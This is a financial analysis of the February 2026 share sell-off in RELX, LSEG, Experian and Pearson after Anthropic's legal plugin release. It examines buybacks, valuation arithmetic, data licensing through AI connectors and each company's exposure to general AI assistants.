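At 2,052p a share, RELX's £2.25bn buyback would cover about 110 million shares, or 6 per cent of the company, compared with about 87 million at the price on 2 February. RELX had used £250m of the total by the day of the results. It committed another £450m for the period to 20 March, according to its *Announcement of Non-Discretionary Share Buyback Programme* (2026).

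UBS, the bank that carries out RELX's buyback, continued to recommend the shares on 12 February, but its price target was 3,600p, down from 4,570p in July 2025. The lower target was still 75 per cent above the market price.

On Friday 13 February, RELX gained 205p, or 10 per cent, its largest one-day rise of the month among the days in these reports, and ended above its close on 3 February. Investors may well have liked RELX's results, but Experian also rose 5.4 per cent that day without reporting any. Sharecast News' *London close* (2026) described a general rally in software shares, helped by lower American inflation. If RELX had moved in line with Experian, perhaps half of its gain would have come without the results.

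### The rebound around 24 February

RELX shares continued to recover the following week. On 19 February the company bought back 1.6 million shares, more than four times as many as on 3 February, at prices between 2,253p and 2,353p, according to RELX's *Transactions in own shares* (2026). Pearson shares had also partly recovered. Pearson (2026) reported paying an average of 920.6p for its own shares on 17 February, about 3 per cent above the close on 3 February and 5 per cent below the close on 2 February.

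Anthropic presented its new partners at the briefing on Tuesday 24 February. LexisNexis said the same day that it was adding Anthropic's legal plugin to Protégé, its own AI product. RELX gained 5.5 per cent as the market rebounded, according to Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. ("SaaSpocalypse" was the financial press's name for the sell-off in software companies, which often sell "software as a service".)

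Goodman thought these announcements had reassured the market. The timing supports that view, though it is hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's briefing from that of LexisNexis's own announcement. RELX bought shares at between 2,322p and 2,431p on Wednesday 25 February (RELX, 2026), and the shares closed that day at 2,415p. That was 20 per cent above their close on 11 February but still 7 per cent below their price before the fall.

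### LSEG's buyback and Elliott

LSEG was also under pressure from Elliott Management, an American activist investor (a firm that buys shares in companies and then presses their managers to make changes). Elliott had recently bought a stake in LSEG. It wanted David Schwimmer, LSEG's chief executive, to review which businesses the group should own and to raise profit margins, which were lower than those of rivals. It also wanted LSEG to explain better why it could withstand AI. Reuters' *LSEG investors welcome $4.1 billion buyback, eye more share-boosting moves* (2026) attributed these demands to a person familiar with the matter.

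On Thursday 26 February LSEG announced a £3bn share buyback, its largest ever, together with its annual results. Executives told reporters that the buyback was not a response to the activist investor Elliott and that they had no plans to sell parts of the group. But companies often buy back shares to satisfy an activist, and Stephen Yiu of the Blue Whale growth fund told Reuters that the buyback would have "bought them time with Elliott". He welcomed it but wanted growth. Frederick Kerr-Smiley, an analyst at the fund manager Ninety One, called the arrival of an activist "really helpful".

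LSEG's forecasts for 2026 were also a little better than expected. It predicted income growth of 6.5 to 7.5 per cent, while analysts had expected about 6.7 per cent. It expected its profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation to rise by about 0.9 percentage points, while analysts had forecast 0.7 points, according to interactive investor's *London Stock Exchange bounces on share buyback boost* (2026). However, growth in the annual value of LSEG's subscriptions had slowed from 6.3 to 5.9 per cent, though analysts had expected slightly less. That measure matters to anyone who thinks customers might cancel data subscriptions because of AI.

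LSEG's shares rose about 4 per cent at first and finished 9.1 per cent higher, up 706p at 8,500p. LSEG's announcements explain only part of this, because RELX gained 4.6 per cent and Experian 4.4 per cent that day as investors bought the whole group again. LSEG rose about twice as much as the other two, and the buyback and better forecasts probably account for most of the difference.

Reuters described the gain as "almost erasing" February's AI-related sell-off. LSEG had closed at 8,234p on Monday 2 February, so measured from that day the recovery was already complete. Reuters probably measured from an earlier date. If 8,500p was still below the end-of-January price, as Reuters' description implies, LSEG must have lost more than 3 per cent on the Monday, the day before the main fall.

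LSEG rose again on Friday 27 February, by 4.2 per cent to 8,860p. Alliance News attributed the rise to investors giving the results further thought. Bank of America also helped the shares by arguing that the market was failing to distinguish data providers such as LSEG from software companies.

### Pearson's results

Pearson's results on 27 February drew a much smaller market reaction. Profit for 2025 was almost exactly what analysts had expected. For 2026 the company forecast adjusted operating profit of £640m to £685m, a range that included the consensus forecast of £658m. The shares were down 0.7 per cent at 954p in the morning, according to Alliance News' *Pearson retains confidence despite profit slip; names new finance head* (2026).

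Pearson also had a £350m buyback, but it had already announced it on 21 January, before the fall. Omar Abbosh, the chief executive, used the results to argue that AI was helping the business. According to Reuters' *Pearson says its AI delivers better grades, general AI does not* (2026), Pearson told reporters that students got better results from the AI in its own courses, while general AI models harmed learning and reasoning. The shares rose later in the day and ended about 1.4 per cent higher, according to Trading Economics' *The FTSE 100 Index Closes 0.75% Higher* (2026).

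### The month-end prices

Alliance gave a closing price for LSEG on Friday 27 February, the last trading day of the month, but not for the other three companies. This report estimates their closing prices from the previous day's prices and the percentage changes that Trading Economics published. Pearson's price on 26 February, about 960p, is also an estimate, worked back from the next morning's trading.

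These estimates could be out by about a percentage point. Trading Economics reported that LSEG rose 5.3 per cent on the day, compared with 4.2 per cent in Alliance's closing prices, and its figure for the FTSE 100 was also slightly too high.

| Share or index | Close, 2 February | Close, 3 February | Close, 27 February | Change, 2 to 27 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG | 8,234p | 7,180p | 8,860p | up 7.6% |
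| Experian | 2,740p | 2,555p | about 2,790p | up about 2% |
| Pearson | 969.6p | 894.6p | about 973p | roughly level |
| RELX | 2,585p | 2,214p | about 2,565p | down about 1% |
| FTSE 100 | 10,341.56 | 10,314.59 | 10,910.55 | up 5.5% |

The FTSE 100 was at a record by then, so a share that had only returned to its old price had fallen behind the market. LSEG had beaten the index, but RELX trailed it by about 6 percentage points, Pearson by about 5 and Experian by 3 to 4.

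The prices on 2 February were also a low starting point, especially for RELX. Its shares had lost 625p in the three weeks before 3 February, compared with 371p on the day itself. By the end of the month they had recovered nearly all of the 3 February loss but almost none of the earlier one.

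## Why would a contract-review tool lower the value of RELX?

Contract review is peripheral to LexisNexis's business, and Anthropic's plugin included no case law. Investors sold RELX shares because they thought a general assistant might later take over work that lawyers now do in LexisNexis. Law firms could then buy fewer subscriptions or demand lower prices. If lawyers got used to starting their work in the assistant, RELX might become a supplier of data to another company's product. The shares could fall even if RELX's 2026 profit was unaffected, because most of the company's value comes from profits many years away.

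### Less time in the database

*Data disrupted*, an article from the investment platform AJ Bell, gives an example of how a law firm could come to need LexisNexis less. A junior lawyer spends about three hours a day finding precedents and collecting case material for a report. An AI agent could instead spot a new brief from a client, search public court records and draft a memo for the lawyer to check and improve. The firm would still need legal material, but its staff would spend far less time in the database, and a manager might ask whether they all needed access.

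The January plugin could not do this reliably, because it had no connection to a collection of judgments. Nick Luff, RELX's chief financial officer, made a similar point when analysts questioned him on 12 February. He said in RELX's *Full Year Results Webcast* (2026) that lawyers might well find other tools useful, but that RELX had a "significant competitive advantage" in any work that depended on the latest law.

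Lawyers have good reason to pay for checked sources. A judgment may be worthless if a higher court has since overturned it, and Shepard's, a LexisNexis service, tracks how later courts have treated each case. AI models can also invent material. Fortune reported in May that rival lawyers had recently found such an error in a bankruptcy filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms.

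The same article, however, describes how Christopher Kercher, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, built the firm's litigation platform on Claude with "virtually no coding background". He gave Claude the chronology, main themes and key excerpts of a case, as one would for a colleague joining halfway through. That material comes from the client and the court file, so a good deal of valuable legal work can be done without LexisNexis.

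The lack of case law also stopped being a barrier in May, less than four months after the plugin's release, when CourtListener became available in Claude. CourtListener holds millions of American federal and state decisions, and basic access is free, according to LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026). North America provides 68 per cent of the Legal division's revenue, according to RELX's *Results 2025* (2026), so the free material covers LexisNexis's largest market. By August, Google's legal assistant could use CourtListener too, according to Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026).

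CourtListener was not a full substitute for RELX's content. In May its operator was still working on a free tool to show whether a case remains good law, and on scanning American case law to fill gaps in its collection. Other companies can obtain many of the judgments, so RELX's stronger defence is the checking and completeness of its content.

It is hard to say how much of the content is exclusive. Ciaran Donnelly, an analyst at Citi, asked on the results call what proportion of Legal's data was public and how difficult it would be to copy. Erik Engstrom, the chief executive, listed public records gathered over decades, some no longer available elsewhere; data licensed from more than 10,000 sources across the group; pooled customer data; and material written by RELX's staff and contractors. He thought the combination would be extremely hard to replicate but gave no percentages.

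### Where Legal's growth came from

RELX's Legal division may grow more slowly even if its content is safe. Michael Kennedy, head of innovation at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters would not disappear because of a plugin. He called the sell-off "more a bet against future growth than against survival".

RELX's own figures make that a reasonable bet. Legal's underlying revenue grew by 2 per cent a year from 2016 to 2019, when LexisNexis already had an enormous collection of case law. Growth reached 5 per cent in 2022, 7 per cent in 2024 and 9 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes print, unlike the earlier ones, which exaggerates the latest improvement, but growth was already rising before then. RELX attributes the rise to analytics and AI tools built on its content. If other companies can supply equally good tools, Legal's growth could fall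 back towards its old rate even if it keeps all its data.

Engstrom said RELX had "virtually no revenue" from workflow software in any division. Large law firms use more than 100 such programs, many of them for administration, and RELX does not try to compete with most of them. It sells what Luff called "content enabled" tools, which draw on LexisNexis material. On this view, Anthropic's plugin threatened the sellers of contract software but not RELX.

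The distinction is useful, but those content-enabled tools are the part of Legal that has been growing. Protégé, LexisNexis's AI assistant, started with about 50 ready-made workflows and had nearly 300 by February. Engstrom said RELX could add two or three more a day. That rate suggests workflows are easy to make, so competitors can probably write them quickly too.

Damien Behan, innovation director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that Anthropic's plugin was in effect a set of prompts that would work with any large language model. Law firms were already using similar ones. Kennedy agreed that little in it was technically new, but thought anyone could now see that such tools were easier to build than some of the companies selling them would like.

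Specialists disagreed about how advanced the tool was. Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* that some of its functions were ahead of what large legal departments had. Few big companies used software to sort non-disclosure agreements, and some sellers of contract software did not offer a way to compare contracts with a playbook. McCarron, who co-founded a business in this field, still thought specialist suppliers could stand out by connecting more systems and storing knowledge from more data.

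### Fewer seats and lower prices

Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, said on the day of the fall that AI would let businesses do more with fewer staff. This could cost information companies money, McMullan said, because it threatened "the traditional model of charging per software user". The comment appears in *Anthropic’s new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, a news report on a LexisNexis website.

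AJ Bell puts the cheapest LexisNexis plans at around $150 a month. A firm with 20 lawyers on that plan would pay about $3,000 a month. If an AI assistant did enough of the research that only eight of them still needed access, the bill would drop to about $1,200, even though the firm would depend on the law as much as before.

McMullan also thought investors were losing faith in the "visibility premium", the extra amount they had paid for companies whose revenue they could predict years ahead. This can lower a share price even if no customer cancels, because investors want a higher return from income they are unsure about, and they get it by paying less for the shares.

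Per-seat pricing may be less of a problem for RELX than for most software companies. Christophe Cherblanc, an analyst at Bernstein, said on the results call that RELX had been insisting it no longer charged per seat, especially in Legal, and asked how far its contracts had changed. Engstrom replied by describing LeapSpace, a new product for scientists priced by an institution's size and how much research it does, but did not discuss Legal's contracts. Luff had said earlier in the call that the number of customers with enterprise-wide subscriptions to Lexis+ AI, the platform that contains Protégé, had more than doubled in a year.

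An enterprise-wide contract keeps revenue from falling each time a firm removes a user, but the firm can still ask for a discount at renewal. A customer with a believable alternative can do that without intending to leave. Legal research has had few such alternatives. Luff described it as a very consolidated market with two big suppliers, one of them RELX. In May, however, Claude gained connections to several smaller research services, including Midpage, Descrybe and Trellis, as well as to CourtListener.

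Any pressure on prices would probably take years to show up in Legal's accounts, because subscriptions provide 85 per cent of its revenue and firms renegotiate them at different times. RELX reported strong renewals and new sales for 2025, but customers signed nearly all of those contracts before the plugin existed.

Deutsche Bank disagreed with the sell-off. It told clients on 4 February that companies with deep proprietary data should become more valuable as new AI tools "look to better data", and called RELX "a mispriced AI beneficiary", Evans reported. The argument has some merit, because an assistant can search a database far more often than a person can, and better assistants make good sources more useful. But a customer on a fixed subscription pays nothing for extra searches. To earn more from the extra use, RELX would have to charge by use or persuade customers that the same subscription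 was now worth a higher price.

### Where lawyers start their work

The most serious long-term risk for RELX is that customers will bypass it and buy legal tools directly from AI companies. AJ Bell's *Why Anthropic’s AI tool is sparking turmoil for data and software firms* argues that investors reacted so strongly because Anthropic had gone from supplying software companies with AI models to competing with them. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist quoted by Goodman, pointed out that many legal AI companies had built products on other companies' models and assumed that the model makers would not compete with them.

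Harvey, the legal AI company, has a connector that lets someone working in Claude use Harvey's legal tools and read the result in the same conversation, according to Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026). Claude plans the work and Harvey does the specialist part. Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, welcomed this as another way to reach customers, since he expected large companies to generally adopt Anthropic. The arrangement poses little risk to a young company that wants more users, but LexisNexis already has the users and might gradually lose direct contact with them.

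Donnelly asked whether RELX would license its data for use in tools such as Claude Cowork. Engstrom said no, except perhaps for small amounts in less important areas. He called the content "the centrepiece of our strategy".

LexisNexis's main rival, Thomson Reuters (2026), took the opposite approach and connected CoCounsel to Claude in May. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, argued that legal work would often begin in general AI tools, but that lawyers would check and finish it in professional systems. LawNext observed that this argument conveniently made Thomson Reuters' products indispensable, but considered the concern about invented citations genuine.

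If a company connects to Claude, its customers may forget whose content they are reading, which would let Anthropic bargain harder over terms. But staying out leaves Claude's users to the company's rivals. Anthropic added more than 60 legal connectors between May and 28 October, according to its *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026), including one for Bloomberg Law, another research service.

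Steve Liechti of the broker Deutsche Numis asked RELX why a lawyer who already used Harvey or its rival Legora in daily work would also buy Protégé. Luff again pointed to the content. Engstrom regarded Harvey and Legora as complements to LexisNexis and said they considered tools from the model makers their biggest threat. That may be true, but investors cannot tell from it which product lawyers will open first.

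### What putting the plugin into Protégé proves

LexisNexis responded by copying the plugin into Protégé, a move it announced on 24 February. Two weeks later, LexisNexis's chief technology officer, Greg Dickason, and Anthropic's general counsel, Jeff Bleich, gave more detail in *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* (2026). LexisNexis had been evaluating the plugin since before its public release, and customers had tried the combined product for several weeks in a limited preview. Protégé could now run Anthropic's instructions on a collection of 200 billion documents, check the citations, and produce finished contracts, slides and spreadsheets.

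This is good evidence that the plugin itself was not much of a threat. Anthropic had published the files for anyone to use, and a company with a large legal library could add them to its product within weeks. LexisNexis did it again in May, when it announced the integration of 12 newer Claude plugins one day after Anthropic launched them.

But the ease of copying also means LexisNexis gained no exclusive advantage. Artificial Lawyer's *LexisNexis Embraces Anthropic Claude Cowork Legal Plugin* (2026) noted that many other companies were doing something similar. Anthropic's five commands were also a modest addition to Protégé. LawFuel's *LexisNexis Unveils Lexis+ with Protégé* reported that Protégé already had more than 300 workflows when LexisNexis launched its new version that day.

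The integration proves even less about disintermediation. Dickason and Bleich wrote that it kept the "center of gravity" inside LexisNexis's workspace, which is true for a lawyer already using Protégé. Investors worried that lawyers might start in Claude and never open Protégé. The article gives no figures for renewals, prices or daily use, which could show whether this was happening.

LexisNexis tested a connector that would have let outside assistants use its content. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026) describes a comparison of an AI model alone, the model with the connector, and Protégé. A connector would fail if the model added citations or legal interpretations that LexisNexis had not supplied, if a user could mistake the model's own statements for LexisNexis content, or if repeating a question did not produce much the same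 answer. Dickason denied that this was "a competitive posture".

The objection is fair. A lawyer who sees the LexisNexis name on a memo may trust every sentence in it, including those the model made up. But the rule also protects LexisNexis's direct relationship with its customers, and Dickason published no error rates that would let outsiders judge how badly the connector performed. Thomson Reuters faced the same problem and decided to go ahead.

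LexisNexis does work with some other companies' assistants. In June it promoted the use of Protégé inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, where lawyers could get its answers without leaving Microsoft's programs. In that arrangement the customer still gets Protégé, rather than raw documents for another company's model to interpret. Engstrom had told analysts in February that RELX wanted its platform to work with products such as Microsoft's.

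By the autumn, LexisNexis and Anthropic were each adding features the other already had. The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026) reports that on 27 October LexisNexis announced it was making its legal content, analytics, news, court dockets, checking tools and law firms' own knowledge available through a single prompt box. The next day Anthropic introduced a tool that compares a legal document with its sources and flags misquotations, wrong page numbers and claims the sources do not support. The tool does some of the checking that RELX had counted among its advantages, though it does not replace a full record of how later courts have treated a case.

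### How can the price fall 14 per cent if forecasts hardly change?

RELX's near-term figures had not worsened by the time of its results on 12 February. Hargreaves Lansdown's *RELX (FY Results)* described revenue as in line with expectations, and RELX forecast another year of strong growth. The simple valuation formula that produces an earnings multiple also works with cash flow, and it shows how the shares could lose a seventh of their value anyway:

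**price = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − long-run growth)**

As before, the discount rate is the return that investors require, and the growth continues for ever.

RELX produced £2,313m of free cash flow in 2025, which is the cash left after tax, interest and investment in the business. Divided by an average of 1,834.4 million shares, that comes to 126p a share. Suppose that investors expected the same amount next year and required a return of 8 per cent. The price then implies a growth rate:

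- On 2 February, 126p ÷ 2,585p = 4.87 per cent. The implied growth rate is 8 − 4.87, or about 3.1 per cent a year.
- On 3 February, 126p ÷ 2,214p = 5.69 per cent. The implied growth rate is 8 − 5.69, or about 2.3 per cent a year.

The fall is therefore equivalent to cutting expected growth by about 0.8 percentage points. The next table shows how little difference the cut makes at first.

| Year | Cash flow per share with 3.1% growth | Cash flow per share with 2.3% growth | Difference |
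|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126p | 126p | none |
| 3 | 134p | 132p | 1.6% |
| 5 | 143p | 138p | 3.1% |
| 10 | 166p | 155p | 6.9% |
| 20 | 226p | 194p | 14.0% |
| 30 | 308p | 244p | 20.6% |

City analysts mostly forecast the next two or three years. An analyst could accept the whole argument against RELX and change the third-year forecast by less than 2 per cent, well within the usual margin of error. Good results therefore could not settle the matter. *RELX Projects 'Strong Growth' and Works to Quell AI Concerns* (Practice Source) reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts called RELX's figures "a necessary piece of the jigsaw" but did not expect one set of numbers to end the debate. The shares were up only 0.3 per cent at 11.45am on the day of the results, and *RELX Performance Fails to Fully Ease AI Concerns* (Kantouar, 2026) quotes Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell as saying that some nervousness remained.

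The 0.8-point figure does not depend on the 8 per cent discount rate. At 10 per cent, the implied growth rates would be 5.1 and 4.3 per cent, still 0.8 points apart. The assumed cash flow has a small effect. If investors expected 135p next year, 7 per cent more than in 2025, the cut in implied growth would be about 0.9 points.

However, the formula cannot show what investors were thinking. The price would fall by the same amount if they kept their growth forecast but required a return of 8.8 per cent instead of 8, which is closer to McMullan's point about lost visibility. It would also fall that much if they expected every future year's cash flow to be 14.4 per cent lower, or if they saw a 29 per cent chance that RELX was worth only half as much and otherwise left their valuation unchanged.

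No company grows at one steady rate for ever. If investors expected growth to slow for only ten years and then return to 3.1 per cent, it would have to drop to about 1.1 per cent in the meantime. That slowdown of about 2 points is much larger than 0.8 points, and analysts would notice it within a few years.

The formula is also very sensitive when the growth rate is close to the discount rate. Deutsche Bank's price target for RELX was 3,700p. To justify that price with the same 126p of cash flow and 8 per cent discount rate, cash flow would have to grow by 4.6 per cent a year for ever, twice the rate implied by the price on 3 February. The bank probably used a more detailed model, with faster growth for a limited period. Still, adding 2.3 percentage points to the assumed growth rate raises the value of a share from 2,214p to 3,700p, and nobody can know now how fast RELX will grow in the 2040s.

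### Were investors marking down Legal or the whole group?

RELX lost 14.4 per cent of its market value on 3 February. Its Legal division made 12.4 per cent of the group's adjusted operating profit in 2025. If a pound of profit was worth the same in every division, the loss was slightly more than the value of the whole Legal division.

A more careful calculation includes debt. RELX's shares were worth about £47.0bn on 2 February, and the company had net debt of £7.2bn at the end of December (RELX, 2026), so the whole business was worth about £54.2bn. Legal's 12.4 per cent of that is £6.7bn, almost exactly the £6.74bn that shareholders lost.

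Investors very probably did not think Legal had become worthless in a day. The division was growing faster than the rest of RELX, and most of its customers had subscriptions. The next table shows how far investors would have had to mark down different parts of the group to produce the same loss, with each part valued by its share of profit.

| Part of RELX marked down | Estimated value on 2 February | Markdown needed |
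|---|---|---|
| Legal only | £6.7bn | 100% |
| Legal and Scientific, Technical & Medical | £23.5bn | 29% |
| Legal, Scientific and Risk | £44.7bn | 15% |
| The whole group | £54.2bn | 12% |

Valuing Legal by its share of profit may understate its worth, because its fast growth and rising margins should earn it a higher multiple. It would be worth about £10.2bn if valued by its share of revenue, which is 18.8 per cent. Even then, investors would have had to cut that value by two-thirds for Legal alone to account for the fall.

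After Legal, the Scientific division is the most plausible one for the tool to affect. It gets 80 per cent of its revenue from subscriptions and about 40 per cent from research databases and reference tools. Scientists use those products much as lawyers use LexisNexis, to find and summarise what other people have written, so the arguments about time, prices and assistants also apply to them. Marking down the two divisions by 29 per cent would be harsh but not absurd.

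The case that such a tool threatens RELX's Risk division is weaker. More than 90 per cent of the division's revenue comes from one computer querying another, as when an insurer's system requests a driver's record, so there are few human users to replace. One of its pooled databases handles about 400 million transactions a day. Engstrom told analysts that generative AI added little to that kind of calculation. A tool for lawyers also has no obvious bearing on RELX's trade shows, which made nearly as much profit as Legal.

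The fall in Thomson Reuters shares also suggests that investors were marking down more than legal research. Thomson Reuters depends much more on lawyers than RELX does, so its shares should have fallen several times as far if investors were marking down only legal products. They fell about 15 per cent that day, according to Goodman, barely more than RELX's.

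## Why did LSEG, Experian and Pearson fall as well?

None of the three companies sells software for reviewing contracts. Evans wrote that LSEG had "no overlap" with Anthropic's tool, yet its shares fell almost as far as RELX's. Investors seem to have expected similar AI tools for bankers, lenders and students, and each company has some products that such tools might replace. Investors also sold data and software shares as a group, without looking closely at each business.

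On the day, an analyst offered a specific explanation for LSEG's fall, but the reports by Sharecast News, Reuters and Evans quote nobody giving one for Experian or Pearson. The case against those two comes mostly from later sources, including shareholders and executives who were trying to rebut it.

### LSEG: would customers still need the screen?

Max Harper, an analyst at the research firm Third Bridge, told Sharecast News that investors feared AI could make software such as Workspace redundant and weaken LSEG's pricing power. If bankers and fund managers could get the same figures and charts by asking Claude, their employers might keep paying for the data but not for Workspace.

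Anthropic's products already do some of this work. According to Anthropic's product page *LSEG*, Claude can use LSEG's data to price bonds, draft morning notes from live news and rebalance portfolios. People have traditionally done these jobs at a financial terminal. Users need a current LSEG data subscription, so LSEG still earns some revenue, but Claude takes over much of what the terminal was used for.

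David Schwimmer, LSEG's chief executive, told analysts on 26 February that traders' licences and activity provided 70 per cent of revenue at Workflows, the business that includes Workspace (LSEG, *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Traders use the software to communicate with each other and to deal, as well as to look up prices, so it would be harder to replace with a general assistant.

The other 30 per cent is worth about £580m a year, or 6.4 per cent of group income. LSEG's shares fell 12.8 per cent, so if every pound of its income were equally valuable, losing all £580m would explain only half of the fall. Either investors were worried about more than bankers' and analysts' screens, or they weren't calculating in this much detail.

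Schwimmer did not expect AI to reduce the number of human traders significantly. Even if it did, he said, each AI agent that replaced a trader would in effect be a licensed customer, and LSEG had been moving away from per-seat pricing for years. This is plausible, but LSEG's income would depend on the contract. A bank that replaced ten analysts with one agent would probably not agree to pay for ten licences, so LSEG would need to charge for the amount of data the agent used.

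Spending on financial data and analytics has more than doubled in 17 years while the industry's headcount has fallen by a quarter, according to LSEG's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), so spending per employee has risen to more than two and a half times its old level. This history offers some encouragement, but for most of that period software could not do an analyst's job, and people still needed screens.

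### LSEG's data inside Claude and ChatGPT

LSEG's main reply was that it could sell data through other companies' software, as it was already doing with Anthropic. On 27 October 2025, three months before the share fall, LSEG (2025) announced that business customers would be able to use in Claude the data they had licensed through LSEG products such as Workspace. The two companies also agreed to pass each other sales leads. LSEG then added OpenAI's ChatGPT, and by July 2026 its *Trusted Financial Data for AI* also listed Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Amazon Quick.

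To use LSEG's data in Claude, a bank first buys a licence from LSEG. An employee then switches on the LSEG connector in Claude and asks a question, such as how a company's bonds have traded since its last results. Claude requests the figures from LSEG's server and uses them to write an answer. LSEG can measure how much data each customer takes.

Julian Dobrovolschi of the bank ABN AMRO asked whether LSEG would hold some data back. Schwimmer replied that he expected to make as much as possible available. He said people often misunderstood the technology and thought a model could take the data once and never need it again. The prices in LSEG's data change constantly, so a copy soon loses much of its value.

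Oliver Carruthers of Goldman Sachs asked who owned the customer relationship when someone reached the data through another company's assistant. Schwimmer said LSEG did, because the customer had to sign a contract with it directly. More than 300 potential users without a licence had tried to reach the data through AI partners, and LSEG's sales staff were following up with them. RELX had refused to license most of its content for use in other companies' assistants, partly to keep customers in its own products.

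A connector may also help LSEG's competitors. Hubert Lam of Bank of America said that MCP, the standard behind the connectors, presumably made it easier to switch between data suppliers, which could make it harder to raise prices or sell data in bundles. Schwimmer replied that LSEG's pricing was in line with the previous two years and that some of its data was unavailable elsewhere. That is a good answer for exclusive data, but it doesn't address the data that competitors also sell.

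LSEG's figures for how much of its data is exclusive need careful reading. Schwimmer said that about 90 per cent of revenue from data feeds came from "proprietary data and solutions", and that 98 per cent of group revenue did not come from public data. The TRADE's *LSEG posts revenue increases across markets segment in 2025* quotes a fuller definition of the 98 per cent, which covers anything that is proprietary, used in regulated environments, embedded in transactions or strengthened by network effects (it becomes more useful as more people use it). A product has to meet only one of those conditions, so the 98 per cent figure does not show how much of LSEG's data a competitor could obtain.

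Harper's own view was fairly positive. The industry experts Third Bridge consulted thought pricing power might move from platforms to data, and that LSEG could earn money from its data whichever program people used. But LSEG earns slightly more from workflow software than from data feeds, so losses in software could cancel out gains in data. In the first half of 2026, revenue from feeds grew 7.5 per cent and revenue from Workflows grew 2.8 per cent. That fits Harper's theory, although Morningstar noted that LSEG had not yet attributed the growth in feeds to AI demand.

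It is also unclear how much money the connectors will make. LSEG said in February that more than 60 institutions had connected. In April, LSEG's *Q1 Trading Update* (2026) reported over 150 customers that had connected or were joining, and in July the company said it had "engaged with" over 200. Because these figures measure different things, they exaggerate the growth in actual users. LSEG was still concentrating on adoption and planned to add usage-based charges to its subscriptions over the next year or more. Morningstar had hoped the July results would explain the economics of the connectors, but they did not.

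Connectors accounted for only about a third of LSEG's AI-related sales discussions in July. Many of the larger customers preferred to bring LSEG's data into their own AI systems through the feeds they already had. Some were also taking the content of Workspace without its screens, which suggests that investors were right to question the future of the screens, but not necessarily LSEG's future income.

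The best evidence in LSEG's favour is that large customers kept signing long contracts. In the last quarter of 2025, institutions including Citi, Bank of America and Standard Chartered agreed to spend £1.9bn over periods of up to seven years. Spread over seven years, that is about £270m a year, or 3 per cent of group income. Benjamin Goy of Deutsche Bank asked whether customers were demanding break clauses, and Schwimmer said there had been no structural changes. The banks signed before Anthropic released its plugins, but they already had plenty of reason to think about AI.

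### Other pressures on LSEG

LSEG also had problems unrelated to Anthropic. Investors were switching into European banks, and the weaker dollar reduced the value in pounds of its American earnings. LSEG said its income grew 7.6 per cent in 2025 at constant exchange rates but 5.8 per cent as reported. RTÉ's *LSEG plans £3 billion buyback amid investor pressure* also cites a shortage of new listings in London and the departure of some companies to foreign exchanges.

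These pressures help to explain why the shares were already low at the start of February, but none of them changed enough on 3 February to cause that day's 13 per cent fall. They may have made shareholders quicker to sell. Shareholders had also been worried about AI for some time. LSEG reported that their questions about it had led the board to publish more detail on data revenue in autumn 2025 and to present its AI strategy at a full-day event in November.

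UBS thought LSEG's shares were good value after the fall, at 14 times forecast earnings for 2027. But it didn't expect a meaningful recovery until there was tangible evidence that LSEG could benefit from AI, raise prices or make money from its partnership with Microsoft.

### Experian: credit files and decision software

Investors feared that AI would eventually replicate Experian's credit records and offer lenders a cheaper score or a new way to judge borrowers, according to *Experian* (Wright, 2026). Madeline Wright, who rejected this argument, helps to manage Nick Train's Finsbury Growth & Income trust, which had Experian among its largest holdings.

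The first part of that fear has a weak basis. An AI model cannot work out from general knowledge whether a particular person repaid their debts. Some consumers also add details of their spending and bills to Experian's records in the hope of a better credit score. Wright asked why anyone would give ChatGPT the same information and get nothing in return. Lenders could also face large fines for breaking the rules, which gives them good reason to stay with a source they trust.

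A new way to judge borrowers is easier to imagine. For example, a lender could buy the same files and use AI to build its own scoring model. Wright answered that credit scores had become a very small part of Experian's business, overtaken by more valuable software that Experian sells on a platform called Ascend. One product, Sandbox, lets a lender test its credit, fraud and mortgage models on anonymised data from across the industry.

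That answer protects Experian from a cheaper score but leaves it more dependent on software, and investors were selling software shares in February. City AM's *Experian and Relx fall as City unease over AI impact outweighs buyback* reported concern that large customers would use AI in-house. Experian told investors in May that AI had made its programmers 10 to 15 per cent more productive, and over 30 per cent in some areas. Banks employ programmers too, and could use similar gains to write more of their own decision software.

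They would still need data to run it on. Ascend supplies the data and tools together, which Wright said saved customers from dealing with four or five suppliers. Customers were also renewing for four to ten years instead of the usual three. Longer contracts protect Experian's income for a while, but they also mean several years may pass before renewals show whether banks want to leave.

Experian's recent growth partly supports Wright. North American revenue excluding mortgages grew 9 per cent while the credit market grew 1 per cent, so the growth didn't come only from extra credit checks. But much of it came from tools built on the data, as it did at RELX's Legal division, and investors doubted the tools more than the data.

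Experian's Consumer Services division may be more exposed to a general assistant than the credit bureau is. Experian has its own AI assistant for consumers, called EVA, but someone who asked ChatGPT to find a credit card might never open Experian's app, and Experian would then earn no referral fee. Wright did not discuss this risk, which is an inference from how the business makes money.

Experian's shares had already fallen 18 per cent in January. On the day of its quarterly update that month, they had dropped 7 per cent by 2pm, according to BusinessCloud, about as much as they lost on 3 February. Train (2026), in *AI*, attributed part of the January fall to a possible 10 per cent cap on American credit card interest rates, which could discourage banks from lending to riskier customers. Experian thought a cap was unlikely and expected borrowers to turn to other kinds of loan if it happened.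 Train considered AI the bigger fear but called the case against Experian "purely speculative".

### Pearson: courseware and exams

A free AI assistant could replace Pearson's courseware more easily than any other part of its business. A student who does not understand a chapter can ask Claude or ChatGPT to explain it, set practice questions and mark the answers. When Pearson presented its results on 27 February, James Tate of Goldman Sachs asked whether changes in how students learn would reduce demand for its university materials.

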